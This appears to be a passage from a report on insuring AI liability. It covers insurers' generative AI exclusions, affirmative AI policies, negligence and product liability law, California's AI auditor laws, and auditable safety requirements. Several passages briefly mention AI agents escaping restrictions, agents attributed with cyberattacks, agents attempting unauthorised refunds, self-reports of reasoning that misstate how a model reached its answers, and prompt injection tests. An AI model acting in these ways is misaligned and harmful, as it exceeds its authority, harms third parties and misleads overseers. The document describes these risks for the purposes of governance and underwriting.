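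Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 but 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force, as Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as exclusions filed for general liability policies, but the records also cover other lines, including umbrella and errors and omissions policies.

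Neither number is a count of policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, and it may never attach the form to a policy. AIG and Chubb can both use Verisk's exclusions, and an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts the standard forms automatically. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. The count also leaves out insurers that sell outside the state filing system, so it may understate their use of exclusions.

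Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the trend toward AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, the head of its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed such exclusions. Studer accepted in the letter that AI agents create some new exposures. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports his argument that many AI risks are extensions of familiar ones, and that nobody will be able to separate the AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few claims.

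Marsh negotiates for insurance buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover. Studer's point about causation is still good, because every AI exclusion invites a dispute about what part the AI played. The shortage of claims is a weaker argument, because new kinds of liability can take years to produce claims and a short record makes the risk hard to price. Joe Lam, the Verisk executive, replies to critics that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some companies at all.

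Both sides could cite the growth in litigation. A study by the broker Gallagher, reported in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. But 23 per cent of the cases were patent and copyright claims, which are a poor guide to the injuries and property damage that general liability insurance mainly covers.

A company that loses its silent cover may also struggle to replace it. Trades Coverage found no *admitted* (state-licensed) insurer offering a standalone AI policy for contractors. Several dedicated AI policies come from outside the admitted market, and Leung and colleagues note that this affects how well a buyer is protected if the insurer becomes insolvent.

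### The policies on sale

Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all sell affirmative cover, but in different forms. Munich Re is a large reinsurer, while the other three are *managing general agents*, which choose and price risks on behalf of other insurers, many of them at Lloyd's.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest reported limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI product misses the performance its vendor guaranteed | $50 million | Measured performance, with regular reports |
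| Armilla | An AI system fails to perform as intended and causes damage | $25 million per organisation | Technical evaluation of the system |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails, for example by giving false information or leaking data | $50 million | Certification against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo | Someone brings a claim over AI-generated output | $9.25 million per policyholder | Litigation data |

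A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal the company's limit. Armilla (2026) announced its own limit, and Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo, announced Testudo's. AIUC's figure comes from Leung and colleagues. These are maximums, and a particular buyer may get much less.

The triggers would produce different results in a case like Moffatt's. Munich Re's policy backs a guarantee that the vendor gives its customers, so one wrong answer would trigger nothing unless it pushed the system below the guaranteed level. The airline, as the customer, could then be paid before any passenger sued. Armilla's trigger seems to fit the case well, since it includes inaccuracies that lead to damages, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Testudo's might not apply if the chatbot was a scripted program, because its policy covers generative AI.

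The sellers also rely on different evidence. Armilla told the Buckley panel that it requires a rigorous technical evaluation of the system, which it either carries out itself or accepts from the applicant. It has turned down applicants whose controls were immature and whose sector and use it could not confidently assess. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive claims that, without years of claims data, the company can estimate how likely a model is to fail. Armilla has not published the claims experience that would let outsiders check this.

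Testudo underwrites from litigation data, according to Insurance Times. Lukasz Szpruch, a mathematician on the techUK panel, argued that pricing from broad trends in litigation is unlikely to make systems safer. A developer that became safer might not pay a lower premium, as with cyber premiums based on size and sector. But technical tests cannot show how often people sue and over what, so using both kinds of evidence would work better than using either alone.

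AIUC ties insurance to certification against its AIUC-1 standard. When AIUC launched, co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular steps to get certified. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an active policy backed by the standard, after 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. The tests drew on real failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection.

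ElevenLabs' announcement omits the failure rate, the coverage limit and the policy wording. The number of tests shows how hard the testers looked for faults, but an underwriter also needs to know how many they found. It is also unclear whom the policy protects. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes cover for agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers, while ElevenLabs invites those customers to seek certification for their own agents. A business that buys a voice agent should therefore not assume that its supplier's policy covers it.

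### How wording goes wrong

A broad definition of AI favours the insurer in an exclusion and the policyholder in a policy that expressly covers AI losses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, reports that Verisk's forms define generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A language model used only to sort invoices still has that ability, so an insurer might argue that the exclusion applies to it. Verisk did try to limit the exclusion to generative AI. Lam told Reuters (2025) that businesses had used other kinds of AI for decades, and that insurers saw unique risks in the generative kind.

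Affirmative policies can have the opposite fault and define AI too narrowly. Bloomberg Law describes one form that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives". If an agent escapes its restrictions and pursues a goal that nobody gave it, the insurer could argue that the agent no longer meets the definition. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, this wording could exclude most products built on large language models. A company that holds both an affirmative policy and a policy with an AI exclusion can find that neither covers a loss if its system meets the exclusion's broad definition of AI but not the affirmative policy's narrow one.

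Some affirmative policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Suppose a shop declares a model version in January, its supplier installs a new one in April, and in June the shop's AI assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund. The insurer could refuse the claim because it never agreed to cover the new version, even if the shop did not know about the change. A policy that covered the product and its purpose, and required the shop to report major changes, would avoid this result, but the insurer would accept some risk from versions it has not seen.

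The words that connect the AI to the loss matter just as much. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" generative AI is usually broader than one for claims "for" a particular kind of harm, and the AI need not be the only cause. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an engineering drawing that contains an AI error and contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even though people reviewed and approved the drawing. The insurer Hamilton has used still broader wording, quoted in Policyholder Pulse, that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. As of July 2026 there was no leading court decision on how to read these clauses, so neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be confident of how a dispute would end.

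Finally, the parties may disagree about how many events have occurred. In a hypothetical example, an AI tax assistant gives 1,000 customers wrong advice that costs each of them $25,000, or $25 million in total. The policy's $10,000 deductible and $5 million limit both apply per event. If the whole episode counts as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If 600 errors came from an outdated tax table and 400 from a later model update, the insurer could face two events and pay $10 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, the insurer pays $15,000 per customer, or $15 million.

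Grouping claims can favour either the insurer or the policyholder. In the earlier airline example, it helped the policyholder because each complaint was smaller than the deductible. The policy therefore needs to specify, before any loss, whether claims are grouped by a shared wrong answer, model version or underlying fault. An insurer can also set an *aggregate limit*, which caps its total payments for the policy period. With an aggregate limit of $5 million, it would pay $5 million under any of the three readings, and the tax company would have to pay the other $20 million.

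## What the law asks of AI developers and what compliance is worth

California's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", and negligence law in other US states is about as general. A court has to apply this general standard to the specific safeguard a company left out. It can compare the safeguard's cost with the harm it would have prevented, look at what other companies do, or find that the company broke a safety law.

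### Weighing cost against risk

The cost comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). During the Second World War, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He compared the burden of adequate precautions (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the resulting harm (L). Under this test, now called the Hand formula, an owner who fails to take the precautions is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, but he did not put numbers on B, P or L.

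Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison is really between the cost of the safeguard and the reduction in expected loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

As an invented example, suppose a developer could add a safeguard to its AI agent for $300,000 a year, cutting the annual chance of a $30 million harm from 2 per cent without the safeguard (P₀) to 0.5 per cent with it (P₁). The expected annual loss would fall from $600,000 to $150,000, a saving of $450,000. This exceeds the safeguard's cost, so leaving it out is negligent.

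The verdict changes easily if the inputs do.

| Chance without the safeguard | Chance with it | Size of the harm | Expected saving | Negligent to omit it at $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | $30 million | $450,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.25% | $30 million | $225,000 | No |
| 2% | 1.2% | $30 million | $240,000 | No |
| 2% | 0.5% | $15 million | $225,000 | No |
| 4% | 1% | $30 million | $900,000 | Yes |

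If the safeguard removes three-quarters of the risk of a $30 million harm, whether it is worth its cost depends on whether the original chance of that harm was above or below 1.33 per cent. Nobody has measured such probabilities for AI agents, and it would take a long time to estimate them from accident records. If 100 similar developers each had a 2 per cent chance of an accident in a year, the expected number would be two, but there would be a 40 per cent chance of one or none. A court with that record could not tell a 2 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. It would have to choose between experts' estimates after an accident had made the higher one seem more believable.

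The insurer owes the whole loss if a court finds the developer negligent, and only legal costs if it doesn't. When the developer leaves the safeguard out and has a policy that covers the full $30 million, the insurer expects to pay $120,000 a year if it thinks the chance of a negligence finding is 20 per cent, and $480,000 if it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, even though the system is equally dangerous in both cases.

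A developer can strengthen its legal defence by recording, before any accident, what it thought the risk was and why it accepted or rejected each safeguard. Like test records, these notes can also hurt the defence. A memo showing that the developer rejected a cheap safeguard against a known danger could support punitive damages.

### Following the industry

Courts often avoid this arithmetic by asking what other companies do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, shows the limits of that approach. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the US east coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver that could have picked up the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The radios were cheap compared with the cargo, so the tugs' owner was liable.

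*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in the United States. If courts judge companies by reasonable practice and not merely common practice, a claimant can cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework against a developer that ignored it, even if most developers ignored it too. This is plausible, but "legal force" is too strong, because the claimant would still need to persuade the court that the particular step in the framework was worth its cost and would have prevented the injury. Elsewhere the paper refers more cautiously to "potential legal weight".

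The case also suggests that a developer could meet every published standard and still be negligent, as the tug owners were even though they equipped their boats like everyone else's. For an insurer, a ruling like *The T.J. Hooper* could be the adverse decision in the earlier example of 200 companies.

The White House Accord of September 2026 may become evidence of customary practice. In it, leading technology companies voluntarily agreed to "self-police" AI development, a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The Associated Press reported that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a signatory had no external auditor when its system hurt someone, the claimant could argue that the company had itself accepted that having one was reasonable. This argument would be much weaker against a ten-person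 start-up that signed nothing. It would also be weak if the signatories did not keep their promises, because custom consists of what companies actually do.

### Breaking a safety law

Breaching a safety statute can establish a failure to take reasonable care without any weighing of costs. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligent in itself, a doctrine called *negligence per se*. The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person, and the claimant must still prove causation. In California, the breach instead creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut.

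Breaking the statute hurts a company's legal defense more than obeying it helps. Legislators usually set a minimum, so a court can find that reasonable care required more than the rules did, even if the company obeyed all of them.

Some AI laws are specific enough to work this way. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator had no protocol and a user died, the family could rely on the statute instead of arguing about what a protocol would have cost. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child safety audits for these operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

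The laws for *frontier* developers, which build the most capable models, are less specific. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* adds that covered developers must report certain critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Most of these reports are due within 15 days. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

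The law therefore holds each developer to a different standard. Suppose one company promises to test every model for a month before release and another promises a week. If both test for two weeks, only the first has broken its framework, although they were equally careful. A cautious lawyer might advise both to promise less. It is also unsettled whether an injured person could use a breach of the framework to prove negligence, since the state enforces SB 53. An insurer should still read the framework, because any gap between what a developer promised and what it did is useful to a claimant.

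New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic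 steps). A developer can rely on an approved code of practice to show the regulator that it complied. This does not by itself defeat a victim's claim, although the compliance documents may help the defence.

Governments can also sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The case could help show how far a developer is legally responsible for actions that nobody asked its agents to take. Its value to insurers will depend partly on which claims the court decides and whether private victims could bring similar ones.

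### Suing over the product instead

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may still be able to prove that the product was defective. In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) allows a claimant to show that a product's design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This resembles the Hand formula with the burden of proof reversed. In the earlier example, a claimant suing for negligence would have to show that the chance of harm was above 1.33 per cent, whereas under *Barker* the developer would have to justify leaving the safeguard out. If nobody has measured the risk, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose, so good test evidence is particularly useful to a developer facing a design claim.

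The claimant first has to persuade the court that the AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction will be hard to apply, because the alleged harm came through conversations that the design made possible.

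Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. The ruling shows that a product claim against a chatbot can survive an early challenge, but it does not bind other courts. A claim that survives is already expensive for an insurer, because the defendant then has to pay for a full defence or a settlement.

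In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and argued, among other things, that their son, Adam Raine, had broken its terms of use. Because the suit makes both kinds of claim, OpenAI could defeat the negligence claim and still lose on the product defect claims. Trout and colleagues treat the appearance of wrongful-death suits as a sign that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. These suits are allegations, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths, but an underwriter still has to budget for them.

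The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect if the company fails to produce evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

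Developers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a European consumer in Jake Moffatt's position would need another kind of claim to recover the airfare.

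These rules give European insurers a reason to demand good records even when liability does not depend on the developer's care. A developer that cannot produce its test results may face a presumption that its product was defective. Each country's own law still governs claims that depend on fault, because the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### California's independent auditors

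On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither makes a developer hire one.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says that audit reports must set out the results, remedies for any deficiencies, the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which is useful if a claim arrives long after the audit.

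SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 2028 to set the criteria. An executive order later brought forward both this deadline, to 1 May 2027, and the opening of the auditor registry, to 2027. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

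That rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may also depend on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to an article republished in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

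The audits may also cover less than an underwriter would like. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) referred to whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, an auditor could confirm that a company has a good procedure for reporting incidents without measuring how often its product causes them.

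The legal benefit of an audit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That reading is reasonable for a clean audit. But the clause covers any such audit that has been performed, whether or not the company passed, so a claimant could presumably use a damning report as evidence against the company.

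It is also unclear which standards will count. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments of 24 August 2026 that removed a proposed state commission and the instruction to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The agency must still identify and consider existing standards when it sets the criteria for IVOs. Until it has done so, a developer can't be sure that its audit qualifies, though it could still offer the audit as ordinary evidence. SB 813 does not create liability solely because a developer fails to meet one of these standards, so missing a standard is not a statutory breach that proves negligence.

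This may change. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The panel also suggested that California consider assigning auditors to companies, which would reduce the pressure that METR's employee described. The legislature would have to enact these proposals. If it made the baseline standards mandatory, a breach might support a claim of negligence per se, and insurers would have a clearer minimum to demand from applicants.

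### Four legal effects of meeting a standard

SB 813 could have offered much more protection. Its March 2025 draft made certification by a state-approved private body an *affirmative defence* to claims for injury and property damage, so a defendant who proved certification would win. By 1 May 2025, certification created only a *rebuttable presumption*, an assumption of reasonable care that the claimant could challenge with evidence (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The final law treats an audit as evidence. A legislature could go further than any of these and grant *immunity*, which bars the claim at the outset. A rule that fully or partly protects those who meet a standard is called a *safe harbour*.

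| Effect of meeting the standard | Victim's claim | Insurer's uncertainty | Developer's incentive to do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The court weighs the audit with everything else | Falls slightly | Remains strong |
| Rebuttable presumption | Continues if the victim can rebut the presumption | Depends on how much proof a rebuttal requires | Remains, but may weaken |
| Affirmative defence | Fails if the defendant proves compliance and no exception applies | Falls sharply and shifts to whether the certificate was valid | Mostly disappears |
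| Immunity | Barred, apart from any exceptions | Nearly disappears | Disappears, as far as liability is concerned |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds its safeguard and obtains a certificate. It still has a 0.5 per cent annual chance of causing a $30 million harm, so the expected harm is $150,000 a year. If the certificate is only evidence, the insurer might expect victims to win 20 to 60 per cent of cases, for an expected payment of $30,000 to $90,000. With a strong presumption, the range might be 10 to 30 per cent, or $15,000 to $45,000. With an affirmative defence, it might be 2 to 5 per cent, or $3,000 to $7,500. (These percentages are invented too.) The insurer's uncertainty shrinks at each step, but the expected harm is still $150,000, and the victims bear whatever the insurer does not pay.

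Treating compliance as **evidence only** preserves the victim's claim and lets a court reject a bad standard. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants' lawyers, argued for this position in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). They said courts can already consider whether a company met a meaningful standard, and victims should not lose their rights because a certifier set a poor one. The drawback for insurers is that if courts could already consider this evidence, a law calling it relevant does little to make verdicts more predictable. It may still prevent a dispute over whether the jury should hear about the audit.

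The value of a rebuttable presumption depends on how easily the claimant can overcome it. Under the amendment in the committee's analysis, a claimant could do so with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption." A claimant in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so this presumption might have changed very little. A law that required clear and convincing evidence would protect developers much more, but it would also defeat some legitimate claims, especially where the best evidence is inside the developer's own systems and the victim cannot easily find it. The amended version did at least limit the presumption to developers, so careless deployers could not benefit from it.

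An affirmative defence gives insurers something they can price and developers a strong reason to seek certification. The SB 813 draft also required "heightened care", which is more than negligence law normally requires. Academic and civil society supporters of the bill argued that independent experts could update the standards faster than a traditional agency. If the certifiers had been strict, the public might have been better protected from accidents, in exchange for having weaker legal rights when accidents did happen.

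The Senate Judiciary Committee described the draft as "near total immunity", because the defence covered everything except intentional misconduct. A company could buy certified driving software, notice serious safety problems, put the cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian one of them killed. Deployers would also have a reason not to investigate, so that nobody could later show they caused harm intentionally. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

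Suppose that, in the example, a second safeguard costs $50,000 and would halve the certified developer's remaining risk, preventing $75,000 of expected harm. If the certificate is only evidence, and leaving out the safeguard raises the victim's chance of winning from 20 to 60 per cent, adding it cuts the expected payment from $90,000 to $15,000. The insurer can then offer a discount of more than $50,000, which gives the developer a reason to add the safeguard. If the certificate is instead an affirmative defence that fails in only 5 per cent of cases, the safeguard saves the insurer just $3,750, so neither company would pay for it unless the certifier required it. The case for an affirmative defence therefore depends heavily on certifiers finding and requiring such safeguards as quickly as the technology changes.

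Ohio has tried a narrower version in cybersecurity. Its Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies an affirmative defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company must prove that it conformed, so the dispute is about whether the programme met the framework rather than what reasonable care required. An insurer can check much of the programme's conformity before it sells the policy.

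**Immunity** removes the most uncertainty and is the hardest to defend for AI. The US government grants it to the makers of certain emergency vaccines and medicines, except for wilful misconduct, but it also runs a compensation fund for people with serious injuries. Without a fund, people injured by a certified AI system would have to pay for their own injuries or rely on other insurance. Immunity might encourage companies to release useful products they would otherwise withhold for fear of lawsuits. But developers that nobody can sue have little reason to buy liability insurance, and without claims to pay, insurers have no financial reason to inspect developers' safety.

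A more promising safe harbour would be a strong presumption limited to what the auditor examined. If an auditor tested a customer service agent for false refund promises, the developer would get the presumption in a case about refunds but not in one about leaked customer records. The developer would lose the presumption after a major model update or if it ignored a fault it had discovered. Insurers would gain some predictability for the tested failures, while developers would still have reason to look for others. The parties would have more to argue about in court than under a simple certificate, and the presumption would be only as reliable as the written requirements and tests behind it.

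## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

A duty-of-care standard has to turn reasonable care into specific requirements, because a company cannot show an auditor that it was "reasonable". For example, the standard could require a company to test its agent on 500 questions before releasing it. Each requirement needs a record that would look different if the company had not complied.

A draft requirement for AI systems from HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, follows a common format, stating a rule and then listing what the assessor should examine. The rule is that the AI system must keep sensitive data, such as personal phone numbers, out of the answers it shows to users unless there is a specific need to include it. The list starts with the company's policies and procedures, which need not be in writing. A policy is weak evidence that the system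 withholds such data. Better evidence would be a record of a test that asked the system for 100 stored phone numbers and counted how many it disclosed.

### Requirements for a foundation model developer

The table gives one possible requirement for each stage of a foundation model developer's work. The deadlines and intervals are only examples.

| Stage | Requirement | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
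| Intended use | Publish the model's supported uses, prohibited uses and known weaknesses | Dated documentation for each version |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test whether the model gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Test plan, full results and testers' names |
| Testing before release | Measure false statements on the tasks for which the company advertises the model | Questions, answers and grading rules |
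| Stopping a release | Set pass marks before testing and hold back any version that fails | Time-stamped pass marks, results and release decision |
| Model weights | Limit who can copy the weights, and hire outsiders each year to try to steal them | Access list, download logs and the outsiders' report |
| Agent permissions | Keep agents off outside networks during tests unless a named manager approves | Network settings and approvals |
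| Monitoring use | Investigate alerts about prohibited uses within 24 hours | Alert log with times and outcomes |
| Reporting incidents | Tell affected customers about a serious fault within 72 hours | Incident report and copies of the notices |
| Withdrawing a model | Be able to disable any version within an hour, and rehearse this twice a year | Report on the latest rehearsal |

The developer has to set the pass marks before running the tests, because a developer that sees the results first can choose a mark the model has already reached. The auditor should also look for exceptions granted later.

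A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. The same is true if the developer publishes the weights, so a standard should require the model to meet stricter pass marks first.

### Requirements for a company building an agent

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can't do all of this, because it did not train the model and usually does not have the weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes such a company responsible for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it develops. The alliance is an industry body that runs the STAR for AI certification scheme. The requirements for a company that sells a refund agent to shops might be as follows, again with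 invented numbers.

| Stage | Requirement | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | List the agent's permitted tasks, documents and tools | Approved list that matches the live settings |
| Dangerous capabilities | Obtain the model developer's test results, and test whether the agent's own tools add to the danger | Both sets of results |
| Testing before release | Test the finished agent on questions that real customers have asked | Questions, answers and grading rules |
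| Stopping a release | Hold back any version that misstates the refund policy in more than 1 per cent of answers | Dated pass mark, results and release decision |
| Model weights | Protect any copy the company holds, and otherwise the passwords and keys that give access to the model | Access list and record of key changes |
| Agent permissions | Require a person's approval for refunds above $100 | Settings, payment log and failed attempts to exceed the cap |
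| Monitoring use | Check 200 randomly chosen answers each week | The graded sample |
| Reporting incidents | Log every false promise, even if staff corrected it in time, and tell affected shops within 72 hours | Incident log and notices |
| Withdrawing a model | Be able to switch the agent off or restore an earlier version within 15 minutes | Report on the latest rehearsal |

The finished agent needs its own tests because the company adds instructions, documents, tools and permissions to the model. AIUC says in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that assessing the model alone cannot show that the company has set up these additions safely. The paper is a July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and AIUC attached the text of its AIUC-1 standard.

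For dangerous capabilities (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the main evidence AIUC-1 requires is the model developer's own test results. This is sensible for a small company that could never run such tests, but the agent's certificate then adds no independent evidence about the underlying model. AIUC-1 also requires the company to check its model supplier's data handling, privacy controls, security and compliance. That list does not include how often the model makes false statements.

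AIUC's example for permissions is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company shows the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the agent's transaction limits and its log of tool use. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report records the pass criteria, the faults, the repairs and the retest. These controls limit how much an agent can pay out, but not what it can promise. Air Canada's chatbot caused a loss without making any payment, by describing a refund rule that did not exist.

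Thresholds need careful wording. AIUC-1 requires formal approval for material changes to a system, such as a 10 per cent change in test performance. If an agent's accuracy fell from 98 to 90 per cent, the change would be below that threshold, even though the error rate would have risen fivefold, from 2 to 10 per cent. A refund agent's threshold should therefore apply to its error rate.

For monitoring, AIUC recommends logging the agent's inputs and outputs, the documents it retrieved, the tools it used and any human approvals. It warns against treating a model's account of its own reasoning as proof, because the account may not match how the model reached its answer. But a full record of each chain of actions and protection against tampering with the log are both optional under AIUC-1. An insurer that expects to investigate claims should require them.

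AIUC also wants companies to record near misses, including how long each fault took to detect and which control limited the loss. These records would help an insurer learn which requirements prevent losses.

### Requiring a process, a safeguard or a result

A standard can deal with the same hazard in three ways. It can require the company to follow a procedure, install a particular protection or achieve a measured result. For false statements about refunds, the choices might be:

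| Type | Example | How a company could comply and still cause losses |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A named manager reviews an accuracy test before each release | The manager approves a bad result |
| Safeguard | Software compares each answer with the shop's refund policy and blocks unsupported answers | The software misses errors |
| Result | No more than 1 per cent of answers to real customers' questions misstate the policy | The test questions are too easy or out of date |

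Trout and colleagues compare a result requirement to asking whether a car can stop within a certain distance, rather than whether it has brakes. The result is more useful to insurers because they can use an error rate directly when estimating losses. A result requirement also lets the company choose the cheapest way to reach the target.

The right pass mark depends on the use. If a shop's agent gives 100,000 answers a year and 1 per cent are false, the 1,000 false answers would cost the shop $20,000 at $20 each. A tax assistant with the same volume and error rate, whose mistakes cost $25,000 each, would produce $25 million in losses. A standard that covers both products would need different pass marks, or a rule for calculating them from the likely harm. The company must also run enough tests to distinguish a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one. Even then, it may learn to pass the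 test without making the product more accurate in use.

Safeguards are easier to check. They also fit negligence law well, since a court applying the Hand formula asks whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. But they can work as designed and still let a false answer through. If a shop uploaded last year's refund policy, the software in the table would approve an answer that matched the old policy but was wrong under the new one. To prevent this, the standard would need a process requirement, such as having a named employee replace the document the day the policy changes.

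Process requirements apply to many kinds of system and need less revision, but on their own they provide the least evidence about the product. An airline could document its procedure for checking a chatbot and follow it every month without ever asking the chatbot about bereavement fares. A standard should rely mainly on measured results for common errors that are easy to test for, such as false refund promises. Safeguards and processes matter more for failures that are too rare or dangerous to measure directly.

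### How four standards treat false statements

Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks handle hallucinations. AIUC led the comparison and owns one of the four. Trout and colleagues say they relied only on the published texts and applied the same criteria to each.

| Standard | Treatment of false statements | Certification | Revision cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Does not mention hallucinations; control 6.2.4 requires companies to define and document how they verify and validate their systems | Yes | Probably about five years |
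| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Its generative AI profile names "confabulations" as a risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce them | No | Several years |
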